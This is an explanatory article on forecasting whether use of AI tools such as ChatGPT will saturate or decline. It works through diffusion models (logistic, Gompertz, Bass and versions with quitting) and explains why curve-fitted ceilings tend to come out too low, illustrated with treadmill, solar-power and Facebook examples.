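# Will the use of AI tools level off or fall? Forecasting saturation and abandonment

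## What would it mean for AI use to level off or be abandoned?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, computer code or sound in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Most people first used it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its many competitors include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The tools now do more than answer questions. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots, a newer kind of assistant within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and buy things for people who give it access to the necessary accounts.

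ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its release. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment* by the research group Epoch AI. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and on 31 July OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users*. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in December.

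Growth like that has to slow eventually, if only because the world has about eight billion people. It is unclear where it will stop and whether current users will keep using these tools. Both questions are hard to answer because "levelling off" and "abandonment" each cover several different events, and a chart of one company's users can look the same for all of them.

### Who counts as a user

Suppose a household buys a treadmill in January. Someone runs on it most days until April, then less often, and by summer no one does. Whether the household "uses a treadmill" depends on what the person asking counts as use and when they ask.

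In the plain sense, adoption means starting to use a technology. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard work on how new ideas and products spread, defines it more narrowly as a decision to make full use of an innovation as the best course available. The difference matters for AI because people can use it without deciding to. CNBC's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that more than 450 million people a month used Google's Gemini chatbot, while about two billion a month used AI Overviews, the summaries Google places in its search results. Someone who opens Gemini has chosen an AI tool, but someone who searches for a train time and finds a summary may not have, in which case they haven't adopted AI under Rogers's definition.

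Penetration is the share of a population that uses a technology at a given time. Measuring it requires choosing a population (households or individuals, one country or the world) and a period. A household that bought a treadmill and stopped using it would still count in a shop's sales records, but not in a survey of use in the past week. Epoch AI's estimates show how much the period alone can change the result. ChatGPT's weekly users came to about 30% of the US population by roughly the spring of 2025, but the estimate for daily users in March of that year was 7.4%. For the daily figure, Epoch AI took 160 million daily users worldwide, assumed that Americans made up the same share of them as of visits to the website (15.7%), and divided by a population of 340 million. Both figures are rough, and either could be reported as the share of Americans who used ChatGPT.

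Breadth is the number of people or firms that use a technology, and depth is how much each of them uses it. A household that runs twenty miles a week on its treadmill adds as much to breadth as one that walks a single mile, but more to depth. For AI, the usual measures of depth are messages, kinds of task, money spent, and tokens, the units of text (each about three quarters of an English word) that companies use to meter and price their models.

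The number of people using AI and the amount of AI use can grow at very different rates. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that ChatGPT had grown eightfold, from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. Over the same period, traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, grew thirtyfold, from 200 million tokens a minute to 6 billion. A few months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* put the figures at more than 900 million users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so the user count had grown by about an eighth while the token count had more than doubled.

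Those tokens are an unreliable measure, though. They mostly come from developers' software rather than from people chatting, so dividing one series by the other does not give tokens per person. The total also rises when a model writes longer answers or an assistant works through a task in fifty steps, even if nobody turns to AI more often. Messages are a closer measure of how much people use AI. Writing for OpenAI, Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many distinct tasks. That is decent evidence that people who stay deepen their use. Friar does not say whether the average includes people who had given up by the sixth month, which would make the result much more impressive.

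### Ceilings, plateaus and the people who leave

Most innovations, in Rogers's account, follow an S-curve. A few people adopt at first, then many, and then the curve flattens as fewer people are left to adopt. The level where it flattens is called the ceiling, or saturation level, and is the highest penetration a model expects. It can be well below 100%, since many homes, for example, have no room for a treadmill. Epoch AI makes the same point with waffle irons.

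A plateau is a stretch in which measured penetration stops rising, and anyone with good data can see one. Forecasters can't observe a ceiling directly, so they infer it by fitting a curve (the next section has the equations) or by arguing about who could ever want the product. That inference may be wrong even when the plateau is real.

The S-curve as Rogers draws it also counts everyone who has ever adopted, so it can flatten but never fall, whereas penetration can fall because people can stop using a technology after adopting it. This is called disadoption, or discontinuance in Rogers's terms, and it can be common. The 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* cites a statewide study of Wisconsin farmers in which, in any given year, about as many farmers dropped an innovation as adopted it for the first time.

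This makes a flat line ambiguous. Suppose a town has 1,000 households and 200 of them use a treadmill. If nobody buys one and nobody gives one up, penetration stays at 20%. It also stays at 20% if 50 households a year buy their first treadmill and 50 others stop using theirs. If this continues, the second town will run out of households that have never tried a treadmill within sixteen years at most, and use will then drop by 50 households a year unless some former users return. A forecaster who saw only the flat line would have called 20% the ceiling in both cases.

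Rogers sorts the reasons people stop using something into two kinds. In replacement, a person gives up one thing for something better, as engineers gave up slide rules for pocket calculators. In disenchantment, the thing disappoints, perhaps because it never suited the person or because the person didn't know how to use it. The treadmill household may have bought a rowing machine, which is replacement, or found that running was dull and hurt everyone's knees, which is disenchantment. The treadmill's maker can see only that the machine has stopped sending data to its app, so it cannot tell which happened. OpenAI has the same problem when a ChatGPT account becomes inactive, since the owner may have moved to Claude or gone back to doing without AI.

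Replacement is often only partial. One of Rogers's cases follows a hundred doctors in Illinois over about seventeen months as a new antibiotic, which the book calls gammanym, partly replaced two older drugs of the same family. By the end, 70% of the doctors were prescribing gammanym, but only 22% were prescribing it exclusively. The rest still prescribed an older drug. Software users similarly use or pay for several competing services at once, which is called multihoming, so a company can lose most of a person's business and still count them as a user.

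The people likely to become disenchanted with an innovation are mostly late adopters. Among Ohio farmers, the rate of discontinuance ran from 14% for the earliest adopters to 40% for the last, and among Canadian farmers it ran from 18% to 37%. Rogers attributes this to later adopters tending to have less money and less education, which makes it harder for them to afford an innovation or get it to work as intended. If that carries over to AI, the most recent few hundred million users are more likely to quit than the first hundred million were. But Rogers also generalizes that innovations people adopt quickly tend to have low rates of discontinuance, which suggests that fewer people will quit AI, since hardly anything has spread as quickly as ChatGPT. Both generalizations rest largely on studies of farmers in the 1950s and 1960s deciding about things like weed sprays and feed supplements, so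 they are a reason to look at who quits AI but not much of a guide to how many will.

Outside pressure sometimes reduces the use of a technology. Rumours about side effects made contraceptive use stall and then decline in several Asian countries, and the US government ended most American use of the insecticide DDT by banning it in 1972.

### Four things that "AI use has peaked" can mean

A claim that AI use has peaked can mean that use has reached its ceiling, that growth has paused, that users have moved between tools, or that total use has fallen.

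At a true ceiling, nearly everyone who would find the tools worth having already has them and keeps using them, so penetration stays where it is. This is the flat top of the S-curve, but it holds only for the product as it stands. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later, and Rogers wondered whether it was the same innovation at the two prices. AI tools change at least as fast. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and by early December had opened it to those paying $20. A ceiling estimated from how people used the chatbot of 2023 may be a very poor guide to the use of an assistant that does the shopping. Use per person can also keep rising long after the share of people using the tools has stopped growing.

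A temporary pause looks the same as a lasting plateau until it ends. Treadmill sales, for example, go flat every summer, and sellers expect it. ChatGPT's growth has also slowed for a time, though it never stopped, so this does not strictly count as a plateau. Palazzolo and Woo report in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late. From 800 million in October 2025, the count took almost five months to grow by a hundred million and about five more to grow by the next hundred million. It then grew by around two hundred million in four months. The company publishes round numbers, so the timing is approximate, but someone fitting a curve in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have expected a low ceiling and would have been wrong.

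Some of that slowdown may also have been the third outcome, users moving between tools. CTV News mentions stronger competition from OpenAI's rivals in the months when ChatGPT was missing its target. When people switch, one product's user count falls but the number of people using AI does not. Detecting this requires a survey that asks people whether they use any AI tool, because adding up the companies' own figures counts anyone who uses several tools more than once.

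The last possibility is a fall in total use, which is what "abandonment" should mean. People would drop one AI tool without picking up another, or keep their accounts but use them much less. The second kind of fall is easy to miss, because someone who goes from forty messages a day to one every Sunday still counts as a weekly user. Even if people chose to use AI less, the totals might not show it, because search engines and office software would keep putting AI output in front of people who had given up on chatbots.

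Large sums of money depend on whether AI use levels off or falls. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) explains that AI infrastructure must be planned years before anyone uses it, and lists user growth among the evidence behind the company's investment decisions. A pause in growth would therefore mean that a new data centre fills later than planned, and a fall in use might leave it idle. Productivity forecasts also rely on assumptions about future use, because workers gain nothing from a tool they have stopped using.

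## How do growth models produce a ceiling?

Forecasters usually start from a growth model to estimate where the use of a technology will stop growing. A growth model is an equation that gives the speed of a technology's spread from the number of people who already have it. The most common are the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve and the Bass model. All of them flatten out at a ceiling. The forecaster either picks the level of that ceiling or estimates it by fitting the curve to past data, and the equation describes only how use grows toward it.

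If 400 of the town's 1,000 households would want a treadmill and have room for one, the ceiling is 400 households, a penetration of 40%. In the equations below, F is the number of adopters so far as a share of the ceiling, so F = 0.5 means 200 households have bought a treadmill.

### Three S-curves

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in the nineteenth century to describe how populations grow. Its equation is

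dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which F grows. On the right, F represents the households that own a treadmill and can be copied, 1 − F represents those that could still buy one, and q is how readily people copy each other in a year. Growth is slow at first because there are few owners to copy, and slow at the end because few households are left to copy them. With q = 0.5, the town buys about two treadmills a year when four households own one, 50 a year when 200 do, and 18 a year when 360 do. Growth peaks at half the ceiling, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first, so going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes about 4.4 years, the same as going from 50% to 90%.

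When F is tiny, 1 − F is almost 1, so the equation is close to exponential growth. When two towns have ten treadmills each, one that will stop at 400 looks nearly the same as one that will stop at 900.

The Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly. Benjamin Gompertz, an English actuary, devised the formula in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. For adoption, it is

F = exp(−b·e^(−ct)), or equivalently dF/dt = cF·ln(1/F)

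Here b shifts the curve earlier or later and c sets its speed. The percentage growth rate shrinks by the same proportion every year. If c is 0.35, a product growing at a rate of 100% a year will be growing at about 70% a year later and about 50% the year after that. Absolute growth peaks early, at 37% of the ceiling, and then declines slowly. With the same c, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 8.8 years, as in the logistic example, but 10% to 50% takes 3.4 years and 50% to 90% takes 5.4. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 6.7 years, compared with 4.8 on the logistic curve.

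*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits Gompertz curves to the adoption of several technologies and finds that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have the highest c. Since c measures only how quickly a technology approaches its own ceiling, a product that a tenth of the population will ever want can have a higher c than one that everybody will want.

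Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published the third model in 1969. It adds people who adopt without copying anyone:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) explains that p stands for outside influences such as advertising and the mass media, and q for word of mouth, imitation and peer pressure. The paper also gives a version for simulating individuals. Each year, a household adopts with probability p because of outside influence, or with probability q times the share of its neighbours who have adopted. If p is 0.03, q is 0.38 and three of its ten neighbours own a treadmill, a household has about a 14% chance of buying one this year. Setting p to zero gives back the logistic curve, which can't start from nothing, since someone has to own the first treadmill before anyone can copy it.

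Those values of p and q are the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, found by combining 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. The time at which new adoptions peak is

(ln q − ln p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

and the share of the ceiling that has adopted by then is

½(1 − p/q) ≈ 46%

In the town, purchases start at 12 treadmills a year and peak at 44 a year, when 184 households own one. Ownership reaches about 81% of the ceiling after ten years and 97% after fifteen. Roughly a fifth of all the eventual owners buy because of outside influence, and the rest imitate earlier buyers.

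An average like this may be a very poor guide to an unusual product. With these values, a product reaches about half a percent of its ceiling in its first two months. ChatGPT had about 100 million users by then, which would put its ceiling at around 19 billion people.

### Where the number comes from

In a technical note to their marketing textbook, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn define the Bass ceiling as the number of customers in the target group, all of whom will eventually adopt. The model therefore assumes full adoption. For any p above zero, however small, the share of the group that has adopted, F, goes to 1, and p and q only determine how long that takes. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) retell Rogers's case of the Dvorak keyboard, which was invented in 1932 as a better layout than QWERTY but never caught on.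 A Bass curve can represent that only as extremely slow growth or a tiny ceiling, because it doesn't allow for people considering a product and permanently rejecting it.

Before a launch there are no sales data to fit, so forecasters have to get p, q and the ceiling from somewhere else. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists the usual sources: managers' opinions, estimates from similar products, and Bayesian methods, which start from a prior guess and update it as sales come in. For generative AI, a forecaster who takes the smartphone as the similar product will therefore start with a different ceiling from one who takes the smart speaker.

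After a launch, forecasters can estimate the ceiling from sales. Langrené and colleagues describe the oldest method, which Bass used himself. The forecaster plots each year's new adopters against the total so far and fits a parabola to the points. With the average p and q, the town buys at a pace of 12 treadmills a year when nobody has one, about 38 when 100 households do, 44 when 200 do and 32 when 300 do. The parabola through those points falls to zero at 400 households, which is the estimated ceiling. A forecaster whose data stopped at 300 would be assuming that sales keep falling along the same curve until they reach zero.

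The estimate also depends on which curve the forecaster chose. Suppose sales in the town have just peaked, with 200 treadmills sold.

| Model | Growth equation | Share of ceiling reached when growth peaks | Ceiling if growth peaks at 200 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | dF/dt = qF(1 − F) | 50% | 400 |
| Bass (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) | 46% | 434 |
| Gompertz | dF/dt = cF·ln(1/F) | 37% | 544 |

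Three forecasters could agree on when treadmill sales peaked and how many treadmills the town had by then, but their estimates of the ceiling could still differ by more than a third.

Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, fitted both the logistic curve and the Bass model to home solar installations in Catalonia, Spain, from June 2016 to May 2024. The Bass fit put p at practically zero, so they preferred the simpler logistic curve. Its growth peaks in January 2023, and it levels off at a ceiling of 118,600 installations, with a standard error of about 1,200. They conclude that growth is close to saturation, with only 6% to go, but they calculated that figure using a total that includes business installations. The ceiling is about 15% above the 102,858 home installations in their data.

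The standard error is small because the logistic curve fits the data closely, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a logistic curve is the wrong model. Callau-Boix and colleagues also estimate how much outside influences sped up or slowed adoption. They find that public attention, which they measure partly by Google searches for electricity prices, mattered more than subsidies or regulation alone. If installations slowed in 2023 partly because people had stopped worrying about their bills, the fitted ceiling would leave out some households that had only lost interest and might still buy.

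### Adding people who leave

None of the three equations has a term for people who stop. Callau-Boix and colleagues state this openly as an assumption, and it is reasonable for panels bolted to a roof. People give up treadmills and chatbots much more easily. The simplest repair is to subtract the leavers from the logistic equation:

dU/dt = qU(1 − U) − dU

U is the share of potential users who are using the product now, and the last d is the share of users who quit each year (the d's in dU/dt are just the sign for a rate of change). Growth stops when as many people start as quit, which happens at

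U = 1 − d/q

If q is 0.5, use settles at 80% of its potential when a tenth of users quit each year, and at 60% when a fifth do. In the town, which has 400 potential users, the lower quitting rate leaves 320 households using a treadmill, with 32 stopping and 32 others starting every year. The higher rate leaves 240 households, with 48 stopping and 48 others starting. If the quitting rate is at least q, use dies out.

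The plateau lasts because households that quit go back into the pool of households that might start. Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that leave no immunity, which people can catch repeatedly. In the town in the previous section, 50 households a year quit for good, so it was going to run out of households that might start.

The climb to the plateau also looks the same as it would if nobody quit, because the equation rearranges into an ordinary logistic curve with a growth rate of q − d and a ceiling of 1 − d/q. So a town with 400 potential users, a q of 0.5 and a quitting rate (d) of 0.2 produces the same curve as a town where only 240 households could ever want a treadmill, q is 0.3 and nobody quits. But a better treadmill that halved the quitting rate would raise use from 240 households to 320 in the first town and change nothing in the second. To tell the towns apart,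 a forecaster needs to count the people who start and stop each year as well as the people using the product.

Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Guarnera and Sebastiani (2019) that includes p and random fluctuations. In this version, use keeps moving within a stable range instead of settling at one level. Use can therefore fall for a few months without the plateau itself declining.

Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, added quitting to the Bass model. Bass built the model for durable goods that people buy once, but marketing researchers had been applying it to services that people subscribe to and cancel. Libai and colleagues assumed that people who have quit don't recommend the service. They fitted the model with and without quitting to American subscriber numbers, taking the quitting rates from industry reports and earlier studies, except for cell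 phones, where they used their own average.

| Service | Years | Share quitting each year | Ceiling from the Bass model (millions) | Potential users with quitting (millions) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 1984–2004 | 8% | 209.1 | 254.8 | 18% |
| Cable television | 1961–2004 | 16.5% | 74.7 | 144.9 | 48% |
| Online banking | 1994–2003 | 16% | 42.9 | 55.3 | 22% |

Ignoring the people who quit understated the potential market by 30% on average. It also understated q, the influence of existing users, by 39% and overstated p, the influence of advertising and other outside sources, by 46%. A company could therefore overestimate the effect of its advertising and underestimate the effect of its customers' recommendations.

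Libai and colleagues call this a bias, which is fair if the question is how many people could ever use the service. But the older Bass model is still right about where subscriber numbers settle. With their cell phone estimates, the model that includes quitting gives a plateau of 209 million, the same as the Bass ceiling, because both models describe the same curve. The 255 million is the number of subscribers the market could hold if nobody ever quit. That reading is doubtful for cable television, because 144.9 million is well above the roughly 110 million households in the United States at the time, and the curve fitted the cable data much less well than the data for the other two services.

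The conclusion that a service can grow by losing fewer customers is more reliable than the exact figures. By one calculation, online banking would have gained about 8.9 million subscribers if it had cut its quitting rate from 16% to 5%, without attracting any new kind of customer.

Small assumptions can change the plateau a lot. If only the people who stay recommend the product, as Libai and colleagues assume, then q = 0.5 and a quitting rate of 0.2 give a plateau of 50% rather than 60%. They also assume that people who have quit come back as readily as new customers join. They acknowledge that no evidence settles this, though some early users of online banking did return once it became easier to use. The quitting rate also has to exclude people who switch companies. Mobistar, a Belgian mobile operator in their data, lost 23% of its customers a year, but about 16 percentage points of that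 was switching. Using 23% in the formula would give a plateau far too low for mobile phones as a whole.

Even with quitting, use in these models climbs to its plateau and stays there. For use to fall in a lasting way, something has to change, such as the quitting rate or the reasons people had for starting. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, get a fall by splitting use of AI assistants into two parts, novelty, which fades, and usefulness, which grows:

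A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + Uₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the use that comes from novelty at launch, α is how fast it fades, Uₘₐₓ is the level that useful work will eventually support, and β is how fast useful use grows towards that level. Suppose 30% of a firm's staff try an assistant because it is new, and 40% will eventually find it useful. If the novelty fades quickly (α = 1 a year) and useful habits form slowly (β = 0.2), use drops to 17% after about 20 months and then recovers towards 40%. If the two rates are swapped, use climbs to 55% after a bit over two years and then falls back towards 40%. A forecaster could easily mistake the dip for abandonment or the peak for a plateau, although the long-run level is 40% in both cases. Alpay and Alpay fit their model mainly to synthetic data, so they show that such paths are possible but not that AI use follows them.

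### Ceilings that move

The remaining assumption is that the ceiling is fixed. In the model with quitting, it can already rise, because a better product may make people less likely to quit. A better or cheaper product can also attract people who would never have bought the old version, as pocket calculators must have done when their price fell sharply.

The best-known way of adding prices to the Bass model doesn't let them change the ceiling. In the generalised Bass model, which Bass and two colleagues published in 1994, price cuts and advertising multiply the speed of adoption. Callau-Boix and colleagues point out that this changes when people adopt but leaves the saturation level the same. On that model, a half-price treadmill would reach the same 400 households sooner, but no others.

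A rising ceiling can restart growth that had nearly stopped. Suppose 380 of the 400 households own a treadmill and growth is logistic with q = 0.5, so the town buys fewer than ten a year. Then someone invents a treadmill that folds under a bed, and 600 households now have room for one. Purchases jump to about 70 a year, because 220 households can still buy a treadmill and they have 380 owners to copy.

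*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) modifies the logistic equation by giving each technology a ceiling that changes over time, so that progress in one technology can raise the limit on another. In its example, the clock speeds and single-core performance of computer chips flattened out, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing because manufacturers put more cores on each one.

Another approach is to add several logistic curves together, each standing for a new wave of the technology. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, does this to describe how far a company has got in using AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Barr argues that a single logistic curve has a "low ceiling bias", because new capabilities raise the limit and a curve with a fixed limit can't follow. Electricity and computing, on this account, both spread in overlapping waves. Barr's waves for AI are:

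| Wave | Adds up to | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning, analytics and automation of routine office steps | 4.0 points | Month 18 |
| Generative AI, including assistants that carry out tasks | 3.5 points | Month 36 |
| Autonomous systems made up of many AI agents | 2.5 points | Month 60 |

Barr's numbers imply that at month 27 the company's score is just under 4 and rising by about 0.08 points a month, roughly a fifth of its pace at month 18. A single logistic curve fitted at that point would put the ceiling at about 4, although the score is heading for 10. A curve fitted around month 48 would also put the ceiling too low, at about 7.5.

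But Barr chose these numbers rather than estimating them from adoption data, and the paper lists "assumption driven parameters" among its inputs. The scale also measures how thoroughly a firm has changed its work, which is closer to depth than to penetration. The stacked curve's ceiling is also an assumption. The three waves add up to 10 because the scale stops at 10, and when Barr lets better AI raise an industry's limit, the rise can't exceed 35%.

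Stacking waves also makes it easy to err in the other direction. A forecaster who can always add another wave can explain any flat stretch as the gap before the next one, so no plateau, however long, would count against the forecast. The method is more convincing when there is independent evidence that a new wave has begun, such as people using the product for something the old version couldn't do. It also can't produce a decline, because each wave only rises and so, as Alpay and Alpay note, their sum only rises too. Barr's curve therefore couldn't represent a company whose staff had given up on all three kinds of AI.

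## How well have fitted curves predicted ceilings and declines?

S-curves usually fit well in hindsight. *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (Crozier, 2020) fits one to smartphone ownership among American adults and another to deaths from the 2003 SARS outbreak in China, and both lie close to the data. But a forecaster has to draw the curve while growth is still under way, when a close fit to the data so far gives very little information about the ceiling.

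### Three readings, four ceilings

Suppose yearly surveys find that 10%, then 20%, then 34% of a town's households use a treadmill. A logistic curve has three unknowns (its ceiling, its speed and its timing), so only one such curve passes through all three readings. If the readings are a, b and c, and equally spaced in time, its ceiling is

[b²(a + c) − 2abc] / (b² − ac)

The formula works because on a logistic curve the reciprocal of penetration closes in on the reciprocal of the ceiling by the same factor every year. Here the reciprocals are 0.100, 0.050 and 0.029. They are closing in on 0.015, which corresponds to a ceiling of 67%, and the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 each year. Small changes in the third reading move that ceiling a long way:

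| Third reading | Users among 1,000 people surveyed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 40% |
| 32% | 320 | 50% |
| 34% | 340 | 67% |
| 36% | 360 | 100% |

In a survey of a thousand people, sixty more users at the third reading can raise the fitted curve's ceiling from 40% to 100%. If 40% of respondents are users at that reading, the growth is purely exponential and the curve has no ceiling.

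Ordinary survey error is about that large. When a random survey of 1,000 people gives 34%, the usual 95% margin is three points either way, so the true figure could easily be 31% or 37%. At 31% the fitted ceiling is 44%, and at 37% it is 133%, which is impossible. A survey of 10,000 people narrows the ceiling to between 58% and 79%, but only if the first two readings are exactly right. If the first reading had been 11% instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise from 67% to 117%.

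Forecasters usually have more than three readings, but the extra readings help less than one might expect. Crozier generated points from a known S-curve, added random error, and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was very bad during the early, nearly exponential stretch and still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear. It matched the original curve only once the points had started to level off. This test was also easier than real forecasting, because the points did come from an S-curve.

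Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test 500 times in *Sigmoids behaving badly* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). They estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings, the last taken when the curve had reached 27% of its ceiling. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they also supplied the true growth rate. Errors in single trials were much larger than these averages suggest. The averages also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the estimates assumed a ceiling between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

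Better surveys can't always solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues describe a kind of growth that stays exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Two towns that grow this way, one heading for 400 treadmills and the other for 4,000, could have identical sales records until the 200th treadmill, so even perfect data up to that point would not distinguish them. A logistic curve fitted to those sales would still produce a ceiling, but only because the curve assumes that the growth rate starts to fall, imperceptibly, with the first sale. A similar problem could arise wherever early buyers differ from later ones, because the first years of data then come entirely from enthusiasts.

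A close fit does not show that the forecaster has picked the right curve. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 paper by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known models and found that measures of fit were a poor guide to which model had produced the data. In *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, Meade and Islam (2006) reviewed 25 years of research and judged that it had conclusively settled few of its questions.

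### Ceilings that rise as the data come in

Most early estimates of the ceiling are too low, so they are biased as well as imprecise. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, and it kept rising. On average, when the number of adopters was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher.

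Suppose a forecaster in the treadmill town estimates a ceiling of 300 households when 200 own a treadmill. If the average from those twelve innovations held throughout, the estimate would rise to 315 when 220 households owned one and to 367 when 300 did. Ownership would not reach the estimated ceiling until 450 households owned one, and until then the town would look closer to saturation than it was.

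The drift occurs even when the model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model itself, and found that in conditions typical of marketing the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and q, the strength of imitation, 30% too high. They attribute these errors to data that contain too little information to estimate all the unknowns. More realistic versions of the model, which have more unknowns, increased the drift in the six innovations they tested.

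The bias is worse earlier in a technology's life. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, simulated growth towards a known ceiling 10,000 times and fitted the curves using two methods. When use had reached 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true figure with the first method and 70% with the second, and estimates remained too low until use reached 30–40% of the ceiling. The second method's estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

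Forecasters in other fields have made the same mistake. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that fitted a logistic model to COVID-19 and predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. When they wrote about it a year later, the count was at least ten times higher. Since the 1950s, forecasters have also repeatedly predicted that world oil production would soon peak, but it kept rising. Not all of these forecasters fitted a curve.

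*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, says the ceilings come out low because a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy. It advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent data more weight. Sandberg and colleagues trace that advice to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) by Modis, who estimated having fitted 15,000 to 20,000 such curves in 22 years. The advice is a sensible correction for a known bias, but it would mislead a forecaster whose market really was almost full.

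The ceiling of 118,600 that Callau-Boix and colleagues fitted for home solar installations in Catalonia could be accurate or too low. It is close to their last data point, and if it were 20% too low, the real limit would be about 148,000. But growth had peaked 16 months before their data ended, which supports their ceiling because estimates improve a lot after the peak.

In the same register, installations of all kinds closely followed an S-curve from 2013 and stopped at 41 in September 2015. A logistic curve fitted to them has a ceiling of 41.8, with a standard error of 0.4. The Spanish government was then introducing a charge on self-generated electricity that the public called the "tax on the sun". Small home systems were exempt, but for about nine months almost nobody installed one, probably because people misunderstood the rules. Growth resumed in June 2016, and by May 2024 Catalonia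 had more than 2,600 times as many installations. Nobody would have put much trust in a curve fitted to 41 points, but its small standard error gave no reason to doubt it.

Official projections of solar power were too low for years. In 2009, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, published a reference scenario with about 240 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and Wagenvoort puts the 2024 total at 1,852 gigawatts. The more likely explanation for the IEA's low figure is that the scenario assumed governments would adopt no new policies and prices would fall more slowly than they did. Wagenvoort suggests that biased curve-fitting helps to explain such forecasts, but that is doubtful for the IEA, whose scenarios come from a model of energy costs and policies.

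Wagenvoort proposes a correction for this bias. It fits a curve, simulates new data from the fitted growth rate and noise, measures how far fits to the simulated data fall short, and scales up the original ceiling to match. In simulations, this brings the median estimate close to the truth. For solar power, it gives about 9,000 gigawatts by 2030, nearly five times the 2024 total. But the solar data are much noisier than the simulated data on which the correction works best, so this forecast needs testing too.

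A second method in the thesis draws on 120 past technologies and produces a range instead of a single figure. It gives a 90% probability that solar output in 2050 will be between 13,000 and 470,000 terawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold spread. Wagenvoort cut the declining years out of the historical series and excluded technologies without a complete S-curve, so the range describes only how far a technology might grow if it runs its full course.

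### The forecast that Facebook would lose its users

The best-known forecast of a decline came from two Princeton graduate students, Cannarella and Spechler (2014). Their paper, *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017.

They began with MySpace, an earlier social network. It had 75.9 million monthly visits in the United States at its peak in 2008 and was obscure by 2011. News Corp bought it for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for $35 million six years later. Cannarella and Spechler treated joining a network as catching a disease and leaving it as recovering. Their model divides a population of N people into potential users (S), current users (I), and people who have left or never wanted to join (R). The number of users changes according to

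dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

The first term is the logistic idea again, with users recruiting potential users at a rate β. The second term is new. In the standard epidemic model, people recover at a steady rate whatever others do. Here, users leave through contact with people who are already out, at a rate ν, so quitting spreads as joining did. This is reasonable, and Cannarella and Spechler cite research on mobile phone networks in which customers were more likely to leave if their contacts had left.

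Companies rarely publish detailed figures on activity, so Cannarella and Spechler used the number of Google searches for each network's name instead. Their model's squared error on the MySpace searches was about 75% lower than the standard model's. They then fitted their model to searches for Facebook, which had drifted down during 2013. The best-fitting curve fell to 20% of its peak around the end of 2014. Other curves that fitted nearly as well reached that level between July 2014 and February 2016, a little earlier than the dates in their conclusion.

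Facebook had 1.19 billion monthly users at the time, according to HuffPost, so an 80% loss would have left about 240 million. Facebook instead reported almost 1.9 billion at the end of 2016 and more than 2.1 billion a year later, and it passed three billion in 2023.

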